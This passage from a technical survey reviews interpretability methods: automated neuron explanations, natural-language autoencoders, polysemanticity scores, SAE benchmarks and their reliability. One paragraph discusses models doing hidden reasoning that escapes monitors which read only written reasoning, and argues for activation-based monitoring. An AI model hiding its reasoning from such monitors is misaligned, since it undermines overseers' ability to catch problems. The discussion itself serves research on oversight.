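1. Show GPT-4 passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation on each token, and ask for a short explanation.
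2. Give GPT-4 the explanation and new text without activations, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
3. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Suppose the real activations on four tokens are (0, 8, 0, 2). If an explanation leads to the prediction (0, 4, 0, 1), the correlation is 1, because correlation ignores scale. A vaguer explanation might lead to (0, 4, 0, 4), which picks out the right tokens but predicts equal activations for them, so the correlation drops to about 0.76.

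This procedure made it possible to explain every neuron in a model and score each explanation. The passages and activations come from the studied model, while the wording and the idea of what counts as a pattern come from the explainer. The final comparison uses real activations, so a fluent explanation that does not predict them gets a low score. Shone and Dunlap note that the explanations often fit poorly in practice.

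A correct explanation can also score low because the simulator, GPT-4, may fail to predict how another model's neuron will respond to a particular token. Kopf and colleagues avoid simulation for this reason. Other researchers ask a model only to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from passages that don't, which is easier but doesn't account for how strong each activation is.

Later systems let the explainer run experiments as well. Liu and colleagues discuss MAIA (2024), an agent for image models that can create new images and observe how a neuron responds to them. It can therefore separate features that always occur together in existing examples, such as wheels and roads, by creating an image of a wheel without a road.

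Tigges and colleagues use agents to write descriptions of language-model neurons. They evaluate the descriptions by detection, assigning activations to a neuron's different modes, simulating its activations and synthesizing inputs. The test on modes is particularly relevant to polysemantic neurons. For example, a reader could use the description "fires on code or on the names of towns" to predict when a neuron fires without having to say which of the two made it fire.

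Descriptions of what activates a neuron can still miss what the neuron does. For example, the automated description of the neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" doesn't mention the name. The neuron's output vector points away from "John", and the neuron promotes the name only because its activations are negative whenever its gate is open, which reverses the vector. An explainer that uses only strong positive activations would have no evidence of this.

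Even imperfect descriptions can help in choosing neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text, using the passages that activated them most strongly, automated descriptions and readings of their output vectors. These detectors generally worked better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Detection relies on the model's own activations, so a misleading description should become apparent when its neuron detects the wrong texts.

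### Translating hidden states into text

Some recent explainers describe a whole residual-stream vector instead of a single neuron. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two networks for this at Anthropic. The verbalizer receives a vector from the studied model and writes a description of it. The reconstructor tries to recover the vector from the description alone. Both start as copies of the studied model, and the researchers train them together to make the recovered vector as close as possible to the original.

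This gives a check that doesn't require anyone to know what the vector means. If $h$ is the original vector, $\hat h$ the recovered one and $\bar h$ the average over many inputs, the score is

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{mean}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}.$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always returning the average vector. The autoencoders in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

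Outside information enters mainly at the start of training. Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both networks on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The summaries are short paragraphs with bold headings, and the verbalizer keeps this style throughout later training. The summaries may therefore also influence how it divides a vector's content into topics.

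The score doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers rely on the initial summaries and a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language. The descriptions often get the general theme right but the details wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. This error may do little harm to the reconstruction if the name still indicates the right dynasty, so training on reconstruction gives only a weak incentive to remove it.

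The researchers tested some descriptions by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". The verbalizer's description at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the description's references to rabbits, carrots and habits with mice, cheese and houses, then passed both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two vectors to the model's residual stream, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description had therefore captured, though imperfectly, something that influences the model's output.

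In another case, evidence from outside the model supported the descriptions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of another language, such as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

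Descriptions of the residual stream can have a high FVE and still produce a large error for a particular neuron. For example, suppose the vectors (3, 1) and (−3, −1) are equally common, and the reconstructor returns (3, 0) and (−3, 0). The average squared error is 1 and the variance is 10, so the FVE is 0.9. But a neuron with weights (0, 1) should have pre-activations of 1 and −1, and it now has 0 in both cases because the descriptions have lost everything it depends on. Comparing $w\cdot\hat h$ with $w\cdot h$ for individual neurons would show how common such losses are.

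Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work, has shifted over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only a model's written reasoning may miss more problems with the model. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activations directly. Written descriptions of hidden states could help with such monitoring if they get the theme right and a person then investigates. Separating a neuron's behaviours requires more precision, because the difference between two behaviours may lie in the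 details that these descriptions get wrong.

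## Measuring how many behaviours a neuron has

Comparing thousands of neurons, or choosing between two SAEs, requires a score for each unit instead of a list of descriptions. Many measures score how similar a neuron's examples are rather than count its clusters or descriptions, because PRISM always gives five descriptions and DUNE's number of subunits depends heavily on the minimum cluster size.

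### Distances between embeddings

Foote proposes several proxies for polysemanticity, all computed from the neuron embeddings of a neuron's dataset examples. They include the largest distance between any two examples, the mean distance over all pairs, and the number of clusters. These can rank the same neurons differently, as three imaginary neurons with 100 examples each show:

| Examples | Largest distance | Mean distance | Clusters at 0.5 |
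|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular groups of 50 | 1 | 0.51 | 2 |
| Two perpendicular groups, of 98 and 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Spread evenly over a right angle | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |

The largest distance is the same for all three neurons, and a single odd example can determine it. The second neuron's rare behaviour barely affects the mean, though clustering is supposed to reveal that kind of behaviour. The third neuron is more polysemantic than the second when measured by the mean, but less so when measured by the number of clusters. If neurons extend from responding to one thing to responding to its neighbours, as Cammarata suggests, many of them may resemble the third. Foote does not compare any of the proxies with people's judgments of the GPT2-small neurons.

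### Clarity and polysemanticity scores

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* defines a clarity score for a neuron from the CLIP vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of its $n$ example images:

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(v_i, v_j).$$

This measure is one minus the mean distance between examples, so it differs from Foote's proxy only in the vectors it uses. Foote's vectors represent the neuron's input, while CLIP's represent the image's content. DUNE's C-Score is a third version that weights the examples by activation and uses the studied model's own representation.

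Low clarity can mean that a neuron has two behaviours, or that it has one behaviour in images that otherwise vary a lot. A second score tries to separate these cases. K-means splits the examples into two groups, $V_1$ and $V_2$, and the score compares the sums of their vectors:

$$\text{polysemanticity} = 1 - \cos\Bigl(\sum_{v\in V_1} v,\ \sum_{v\in V_2} v\Bigr).$$

Adding vectors strengthens what the images share relative to what is unique to each. Suppose a neuron has 30 images and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.2. Its clarity is 0.2, but if k-means splits the images into two groups of 15, the groups' vector sums have a cosine similarity of 0.79, so polysemanticity is 0.21. Another neuron might have 15 identical images of one thing and 15 identical images of another, with the two groups' vectors perpendicular. Its clarity is higher, at 0.48, but its polysemanticity is 1.

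The polysemanticity score doesn't depend on how common each behaviour is. With 29 images of one thing and one of another, clarity rises to 0.93 but polysemanticity stays at 1. The score can therefore reveal rare behaviours, but a single stray image can also raise it. It also can't distinguish two behaviours from five, because it is always calculated by splitting the images into two groups.

SemanticLens also tested another version, which measures how much clearer the examples become once they are split, but this version agreed less well with people's judgments.

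### The effect of the encoder

The clarity score also depends on how similar CLIP's embeddings of any two images tend to be. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of photographs in three encoders. It was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. A neuron that responded to images at random would therefore have a clarity of about 0.52 with that version of CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3. When they scored SAE features by the similarity of their activating images, the scores were consistently highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

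Their alternative requires no labels or other model. It represents each image as the set of SAE features active on it. A feature's score is the average overlap between the sets for pairs of images that activate it, measured by Jaccard similarity as in CircuitLens. In the SAEs trained on DINOv3, the correlation between this score and the embedding-based one was usually above 0.75.

This score uses only the studied model and its SAE, but it measures a feature's context as well as its meaning. A feature for the colour red may be active on apples, buses and sunsets, which have few other features in common, so it would score low despite having one meaning. Clustering the activations of a whole layer has the same weakness.

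### Comparing a score with chance

Another way to interpret a raw score is to compare it with what the same calculation gives when there is nothing to find. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, do this for channels of the image classifier ResNet-50. They take the 50 image patches that activate a channel most, convert them to CLIP vectors, and use k-means to form between two and five clusters. Three scores describe the result:

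- $S$ measures how well separated the clusters are. If a patch's average distance is $a$ to its own cluster and $b$ to the nearest other one, the patch scores $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and $S$ is the average over patches.
- $Q$ measures how closely the clusters match the images' class labels. It is their normalized mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two are independent.
- $D$ measures how clearly each cluster can be named. It compares the cluster's average vector with 1,602 text prompts and takes the gap between the best match and the second best.

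For each score $X$, Gupta and Kumar compute 20 values on randomized data, the "null" values, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The calibrated score is

$$\hat X = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(X-\mu)/\sigma}},$$

which is 0.5 when the real score equals the average null value and approaches 1 when it is far above. The Polysemanticity Index is the product $\hat S\hat Q\hat D$, so a channel at chance level on all three scores gets 0.125.

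Calibration prevents the class-label score from being misleadingly high. Suppose the 50 patches come from 50 different classes and fall into two clusters of 25. The normalized mutual information is about 0.30, which looks like a moderate match, but it arises only because each class occurs once. Shuffling the cluster labels gives 0.30 again, so the calibrated score is 0.5, meaning the match is no better than chance.

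For $S$, Gupta and Kumar describe a different null, in which all the vectors are rotated at random, and they say this destroys the vectors' geometric structure. But a rotation leaves every distance between vectors unchanged, so the clusters and their separation stay the same, apart from any effect of k-means's random starting points. (This follows from the definition, but Gupta and Kumar don't mention it.) The real score should then be close to the null average. But they report that $\hat S$ perfectly distinguishes real channels in the last block from null data, which is hard to reconcile with the procedure they describe.

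$D$ is also flawed because clusters that are easy to name score well even if they share a name. For example, two clusters that both clearly match "dog" would score well. The prompts also include six wordings of each concept, so unless the calculation groups them, the two best matches may be two wordings of the same concept.

The full index separates real channels in the last block from null data with an AUC of 0.987, but its ranking of the channels is much less reliable. When Gupta and Kumar repeated the ranking with fewer patches, its correlation with the ranking from 50 patches was 0.21 for 10 patches, 0.41 for 30 and 0.42 for 40. The last figure is low, given that the 40 strongest patches are all among the 50 strongest. Changing the text encoder also gave a correlation of only 0.21 between the old and new values of $D$. The index may therefore detect that a channel's patches have some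 structure, but it does not reliably show which channels are the most polysemantic.

Channels in the last block scored higher than those in the block before it, and Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity grows with depth. The labels could explain part of this difference. Late channels respond to objects and their parts, which match class labels and short prompts better than the textures that earlier channels respond to. An earlier channel that responds to two unrelated textures could score low because neither texture matches a class label.

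Gupta and Kumar also used the index to select ten high-scoring channels for an intervention. They replaced the most activating patch of an image with another patch from the same cluster, which raised the channel's activation, whereas a patch from the channel's other cluster lowered it. The drop is surprising because patches from both clusters are among the channel's 50 strongest. The surroundings of the inserted patch may matter, and so may differences in strength between the clusters.

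### Different measures, different winners

Bağcı and colleagues scored the same units in several ways, so their results show how far the measures agree. Three vision-language models compared units from twelve methods, two at a time. They were given the nine images that most activated each unit and selected the unit whose images had more in common. The table gives some of the results for DINOv2-B/14 as percentages; lower polysemanticity is better. PCA uses the directions along which activations vary most, and Semi-NMF rebuilds each activation vector from non-negative amounts of learned directions.

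| Units | Judges' win rate | C-Score | CLIP clarity | CLIP polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 42.79 | 36.20 | 59.91 | 23.45 |
| PCA | 53.91 | 32.95 | 62.84 | 23.45 |
| Semi-NMF | 78.12 | 51.18 | 55.90 | 21.69 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 57.00 | 56.92 | 65.53 | 15.04 |
| DUNE | 66.88 | 64.85 | 67.98 | 15.07 |

The judges ranked Semi-NMF first, and it easily beat the original units on C-Score, but it had lower clarity than the original units. PCA had higher clarity than the original units but a lower C-Score. Either method could therefore look better or worse than the original units, depending on which of these measures was used. DUNE came first or second on all four measures, so its advantage over the original units doesn't depend on which one we trust.

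The judges see nine images per unit, while clarity uses 30 and the C-Score uses 100. The C-Score uses the representation at the position where the unit is most active. Clarity uses CLIP's vector for the image, and Bağcı and colleagues do not mention cropping the image the way SemanticLens does. Their instructions to the judges also count a shared colour or texture as coherent. A unit that responds to brickwork in the corners of otherwise different photographs could therefore get high ratings from the judges and a high C-Score but low clarity. Something like this may explain the Semi-NMF results, though nobody has tested it.

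The judges' rankings also vary between models. On another vision transformer, Semi-NMF fell to eighth of twelve methods. The reported confidence intervals are narrow, about 1.5 points either way, but their calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent. Each sampled unit was compared with units from all eleven other methods, so one unusually clear unit could win many times.

A method can score high on one measure and worst on another. Among the variants of DUNE, the directions k-means found in raw activations had more than twice the C-Score of a random division of the weights, but the judges ranked them last, behind the random division. Bağcı and colleagues trained four SAEs. In layer 13 of the small Gemma model, the Archetypal SAE did best of the four when a judge had to spot the passage that didn't belong, and worst when explanations were used to predict activation strength.

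### Evaluating SAEs

Foote hoped that distances between neuron embeddings would help evaluate SAEs, because the usual measures, such as reconstruction error and the number of active features, capture little about meaning. Researchers now have many more measures but no settled standard. For example, *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) scores SAEs by reconstruction, by the similarity of the images that activate a feature, and by class purity, which is based on the most common class among those images. A feature for dogs in general would have low purity if the classes were individual breeds.

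*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard test suite for language-model SAEs. None of the six uses neuron embeddings. Two of them test whether removing selected features has a targeted effect on a classifier. When many features were removed, scores on these two measures got worse as SAEs received more training. The six measures ranked four very different SAEs in broadly similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.44. For four similar SAEs, the average correlation was 0.08, so which SAE ranked highest depended largely on the measure used.

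Chanin could check some of the measures against the truth using synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features. Researchers could test polysemanticity scores in a similar way, by building neurons with a known number of behaviours and seeing whether the score recovers that number.

A plain average over features can also hide poor interpretability in the few features that supply a disproportionate share of the activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that the ten most frequently active features supply a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. In an SAE with 16,000 features, ten features make up less than 0.1% of a plain average, so they could all be uninterpretable without visibly changing it. Zhang and Wang report that the features with the largest shares of activation are less interpretable and more redundant than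 the rest, so they propose giving these features more weight.

### Training an SAE to have close embeddings

Foote also turned the distance between embeddings into a training penalty. For each SAE feature $j$, training keeps a running average $\bar h_j$ of the inputs that activated it. Every time the feature is active on an input $h$, the average changes to

$$\bar h_j \leftarrow 0.9\,\bar h_j + 0.1\,h.$$

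The penalty is the cosine distance between the embedding of this average and the embedding of the current input, added up over the inputs in a batch and the features active on each:

$$L_N = \sum_{h}\ \sum_{j\ \text{active on}\ h}\bigl[1-\cos(\bar h_j\odot w_j,\ h\odot w_j)\bigr].$$

Here $w_j$ holds the feature's input weights. Training stores the average input, not the average embedding, because the weights keep changing and the embedding has to use their current values. The full loss is

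$$L = \mathrm{MSE} + \lambda_1\lVert a\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 L_N,$$

where MSE is the reconstruction error, $\lVert a\rVert_1$ is the total size of the feature activations, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

The penalty is almost zero for a feature with one behaviour. If a feature has two equally common behaviours with perpendicular embeddings of equal length, the average embedding lies halfway between them, and the penalty is about 0.29 on each input. If one of those behaviours accounts for only 2% of the inputs, the average penalty is about 0.02. The penalty therefore does little to discourage rare second behaviours, which barely affect the mean distance for the same reason.

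Foote tried the penalty on a very small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network has one hidden layer of 64 neurons. Foote trained two SAEs with 512 features each, one in the standard way and one with the penalty. The penalty was switched on after 200 steps, about 40% of the way through training, so that the features could settle first.

| | Standard SAE | With the penalty |
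|---|---|---|
| Largest distance between embeddings | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Mean distance between embeddings | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Features that never activate | 23.8% | 3.7% |
| Features active per input | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Test images that activate a feature | 7 | 32 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Loss of classification accuracy | 1.5 points | 4.6 points |

The distances and the number of dead features, which never activate, both fell sharply. But the SAE's reconstruction got worse, and the network lost three times as much accuracy when it used the reconstructed layer. The number of active features per input rose from about 12 to about 47, which is a lot for a layer of 64 neurons.

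Foote expected more monosemantic features to respond to fewer images, but suggests they became broader instead. One feature responds to lines or curves across the middle of the image and makes the network more likely to answer 9, 6 or 4. The embeddings of its examples are only 0.01 apart on average. Foote tentatively considers the new features easier to interpret, but recommends that readers look at them and decide for themselves.

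The fall in distance is weak evidence that the features became more monosemantic, because the penalty trains the SAE to reduce that distance. The SAE can also reduce the distance in a way that is unrelated to meaning. The following argument is derived from the formula, not taken from Foote's paper, and assumes that the SAE's inputs are never negative, which is true if the hidden layer uses ReLU.

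If a feature is active on the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) and has weights (1, 1), its embeddings are the same as the inputs, and the distance between them is 0.20. With weights (1, 0.1), the embeddings become (2, 0.1) and (1, 0.2), and the distance falls to 0.01. If the second weight is zero, both embeddings lie along the first coordinate and the distance is zero. Any feature that depends on a single coordinate therefore gets a perfect score, even if it copies a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

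In the MNIST experiment, 64 features could each copy one neuron of the hidden layer. They would reconstruct the layer exactly with no distance penalty, so only the sparsity term would penalise them, but the SAE would not have separated the neurons as intended. The higher reconstruction error shows that training did not end at this solution, but the features may still have moved towards it by relying on fewer neurons each. Counting each feature's large weights in the two SAEs would show whether they did.

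The drop in dead features is more interesting, because the penalty applies only to active features and doesn't reward reviving dead ones. Foote did not investigate the cause but speculates that limiting each feature more narrowly forces the SAE to use more features. But the two SAEs also differ in sparsity, and features are less likely to be dead when more are active on each input. A fairer comparison would weaken the standard SAE's sparsity penalty until 9.1% of its features were active, then compare the dead features, accuracy and distances again. Foote calls the experiment early-stage research on a toy model and leaves open whether the results would carry over to larger models.

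## What structure each kind of representation adds

In his abstract, Foote describes neuron embeddings as "removing the risk" of introducing outside structure, but in the method section he writes only that they reduce that risk. The second wording is more accurate because a neuron embedding needs no labels or second model, but still depends on the axes in which the model's vectors are written and on the corpus that supplies the examples.

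### The choice of axes

The neuron in the earlier worked example has weights $w = (3, 3, 0.1)$ and receives the hidden states $h_a = (2, 0, 5)$ and $h_b = (0, 2, 5)$. Suppose we turn the first two axes by 45 degrees and write the same vectors in the new coordinates:

$$w = (4.24, 0, 0.1), \quad h_a = (1.41, -1.41, 5), \quad h_b = (1.41, 1.41, 5).$$

Both weighted sums are still 6.5, but both neuron embeddings are now (6, 0, 0.5), so their cosine similarity has risen from about 0.007 to 1. Clustering would find two behaviours with the old axes and one with the new.

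Rotation doesn't affect the neuron's weighted sum, because the sum is a dot product and depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, which rotation preserves. The elementwise product does change, because it keeps the terms of the sum separate, and how the total divides into terms depends on the axes. Here the new first axis lies midway between the two old ones, and both inputs have the same coordinate on it. They differ only along the new second axis, where the neuron's weight is zero, so their elementwise products are identical.

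If we rotated the axes until the first one pointed along $w$, every weight except the first would be zero. All the inputs that give a positive weighted sum would then have embeddings pointing the same way, and every neuron would look monosemantic. The cosine of the plain hidden states is 25/29 however we rotate the axes. Multiplying by the weights therefore removes irrelevant information but makes the embeddings depend on the choice of axes.

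Random axes would have a milder effect. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, if two hidden states each have a cosine of $c$ with $w$, the distance between their embeddings in randomly rotated axes is approximately

$$\frac{1-\cos(h_a,h_b)}{1+2c^2}.$$

This comes from averaging over all rotations and is not Foote's result. With $c = 0.3$, every distance shrinks by about 15%, so clustering the embeddings would be much like clustering the plain hidden states. In GPT2-small, however, multiplying by the weights increased the distance between clusters, which suggests that the model's actual axes differ from random ones in a way that affects the method.

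### Preferred axes in trained transformers

In theory, the axes of a transformer's residual stream have no special status. Each layer reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so we could rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to compensate without changing the model's outputs. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated why trained models have preferred axes anyway in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023).

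One study examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 entries in its residual stream. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the entries sometimes took extreme values. If the model's features lay in directions unrelated to the axes, each feature would spread over many entries, and such outliers should not appear.

They also measured the kurtosis of each token's vector. Unlike ROTATE, they did not subtract 3, so a bell curve scores 3. The scores were far above 3 in the model's own axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. This is a good reply to the rotation example, because the model's own axes are not an arbitrary choice.

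The model doesn't need these axes, however. When Elhage and colleagues rotated the trained model and adjusted its matrices, its loss barely changed. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers also learned just as well. When all the layers shared one rotation, the outliers disappeared from the stream but remained in the axes in which the layers computed. When each layer had its own rotation, the outliers nearly disappeared there too.

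After ruling out layer normalization and finding strong evidence against rounding errors, they suspected Adam, the training algorithm, because it scales the updates to each stored weight separately, but they did not prove this. Caples and Neuhaus, who later took up the question, also describe entries that vary widely in scale, although in theory they should be alike.

Preferred axes therefore exist, but they need not represent anything. The outliers involve at most 5% of the entries in a typical layer, and they may be the kind of entry that Timkey and van Schijndel found to dominate cosine similarity but not predictions. If so, Foote's clusters may have improved mainly because the weights reduced the influence of a few very large entries. That would be useful but would not show that the remaining several hundred axes divide a neuron's input into meaningful parts.

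### Inputs that are themselves neurons

The axes are much less arbitrary when each entry of the hidden state is the activation of an earlier neuron, because the activation function works on one entry at a time. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same input is (0, −1.41), and ReLU turns it into (0, 0). The results have different lengths, so they can't be the same vector in different coordinates, which means that rotating the axes would change what the network computes.

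The contribution vectors of PURE and DUNE have this advantage, since their entries stand for channels or neurons. Neuron embeddings also have it in a plain MLP, where each layer receives the previous layer's activations, but not in GPT2-small, where the neurons read from the residual stream. Even when the entries stand for neurons, those neurons may each have several behaviours, so a fixed axis isn't necessarily meaningful.

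CircuitLens suggests a way around the problem in transformers. The contributions it calculates depend on dot products between the vectors that units write and read, and these dot products don't change when the residual stream is rotated. The same calculation would work with the model's own neurons and attention heads instead of transcoder features, which would keep the representation internal. But the representation vectors would be much longer. A neuron in the last layer of GPT2-small has 33,792 neurons in earlier layers, compared with 768 entries in the model's hidden state.

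### The corpus behind the examples

Better axes don't help if the examples are unrepresentative. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences from several corpora that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model. The strongest examples from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels showed characters taking things out of pockets or briefcases. Anyone using only one corpus would have seen a clear pattern and probably accepted it.

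To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues examined sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. A set contained either a neuron's strongest examples, the sentences furthest along a random direction in the space of BERT's final hidden state, or a random selection. Their "neurons" are entries of that hidden state, not hidden units of an MLP.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
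|---|---|---|
| A neuron's strongest examples | 25 | 80% |
| A random direction's strongest examples | 33 | 82% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% |

Neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four corpora. Random directions seemed just as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in the examples that activate a direction most strongly is not evidence that the model uses that direction.

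Two properties of BERT's vectors help explain this. Sentences with similar meanings have vectors close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so a different corpus puts different sentences at the far end. Some words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction, but usually in only one corpus. This trend appeared for 27% of the neuron–word pairs in novels, 23% in the Wikipedia passages, and 7.4% in both.

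The results of every method that starts from examples depend on which examples the corpus contains. The neuron in the worked example would seem to have one behaviour if the corpus contained only inputs like $h_a$, and a different one if it contained only inputs like $h_b$. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that the probing dataset determines which concepts DUNE can find.

Foote suggests that clustering could help with the illusion because it lets a reader take in many more examples. He describes the illusion as missing behaviours that appear at weaker activations by looking only at the strongest ones. Clustering may well help with that, but it can't reveal behaviours that occur only in another corpus. Collecting examples from several corpora and clustering them together would be more useful. If the song questions and the dated sentences activated a neuron through the same inputs, they would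 fall into one group despite their different topics.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their directions from data, so they avoid the residual stream's fixed axes. But they can find interpretable features even in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size.

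A language model wrote explanations of 100 features from each SAE, then used each explanation to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a passage. In the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the scores fell almost to chance. The interpretable structure in the random networks therefore seems to come from the tokens, because a random network scrambles their vectors but still gives the same token a similar vector each time.

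A feature that fires on one word is easy to explain, which helps random networks get good scores. To compare how complex the features were, the researchers used entropy to measure how evenly a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is divided equally among eight. It rose in later layers of the trained models, where features tended to respond to more varied words, but stayed low in the random networks.

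Earlier evidence also indicates that training makes a difference. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with random weights. They found many single-token features but could not make much sense of the others. Heap and colleagues confirm that the scores of trained and random networks differ more in small models. They argue that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned features in a trained network, but they do not claim that SAEs fail to find them.

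*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the language model unchanged and restricted the SAE's training. In the mildest version, the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for features from fully trained SAEs.

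The restricted SAEs also did as well on an editing test, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. The test replaces some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leaves the language as French.

A minimum cosine of 0.8 still leaves room for learning, because a direction can meet it and have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point. Versions that fixed the directions completely did worse. In one type of SAE, the explained variance was 0.58, compared with 0.85 after full training. In another, the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. The tests can therefore detect some of what an SAE learns, but random directions do well enough on them that a respectable score means little unless it is compared with the score for random directions.

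Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%, mostly the common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features, just as DUNE can reconstruct a unit exactly from an arbitrary division of its weights. The researchers present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of SAEs in general.

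*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations, using image data. Scores that match features to concept annotations fell sharply in both controls, so human labels, which are external structure, helped to detect that an SAE had learned nothing. By contrast, a measure called CKNNA was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

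### SAEs trained from different seeds

If an SAE simply uncovered the features a model uses, the random seed that determines its starting weights shouldn't matter much. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed and paired up their features. They counted a feature as shared if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner.

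Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features, and two larger ones trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the others. Many of these features had good explanations, so a feature that is easy to interpret may still depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

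The overlap depends on the SAE. Older ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the most active features. Longer training also increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that suitable design choices can make SAEs much more consistent, and they report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This score is the average similarity over pairs of matched features, not the share of features above a cut-off. It would also be 0.80 if 70% of features had perfect partners and the rest had partners with a similarity of only 0.33. The result shows that low consistency isn't inevitable, but a sizeable minority of features could still depend on the seed.

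Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied that minority by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, but removing the stable ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. The explanations of unstable features tended to mention fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

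Although the unstable features differed between seeds, together they covered much the same part of the space each time. The rotation problem reappears here in another form. Suppose one SAE has three features that point along the three axes of a space, and another has features that point along

$$\tfrac13(2, 2, -1),\qquad \tfrac13(-1, 2, 2),\qquad \tfrac13(2, -1, 2).$$

These directions are also at right angles to each other and span the same space, but none has a cosine above 0.67 with any axis. With a cut-off of 0.7, the two SAEs would share no features. The directions would therefore depend on the seed, although the space they span would be a property of the model.

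The actual overlap is a weaker result than this example suggests. The unstable features spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, so finding the same region again doesn't narrow down their content much. Still, Gerasimov and colleagues give a good reason not to dismiss unstable features as pure noise.

Getting the same answer each time an analysis is repeated doesn't prove that the answer is right. Clustering neuron embeddings involves no random step, so it gives the same clusters every time on the same data. Yet in the worked example, it consistently finds two behaviours in the original axes and one in the rotated axes.

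### Another model's idea of similarity

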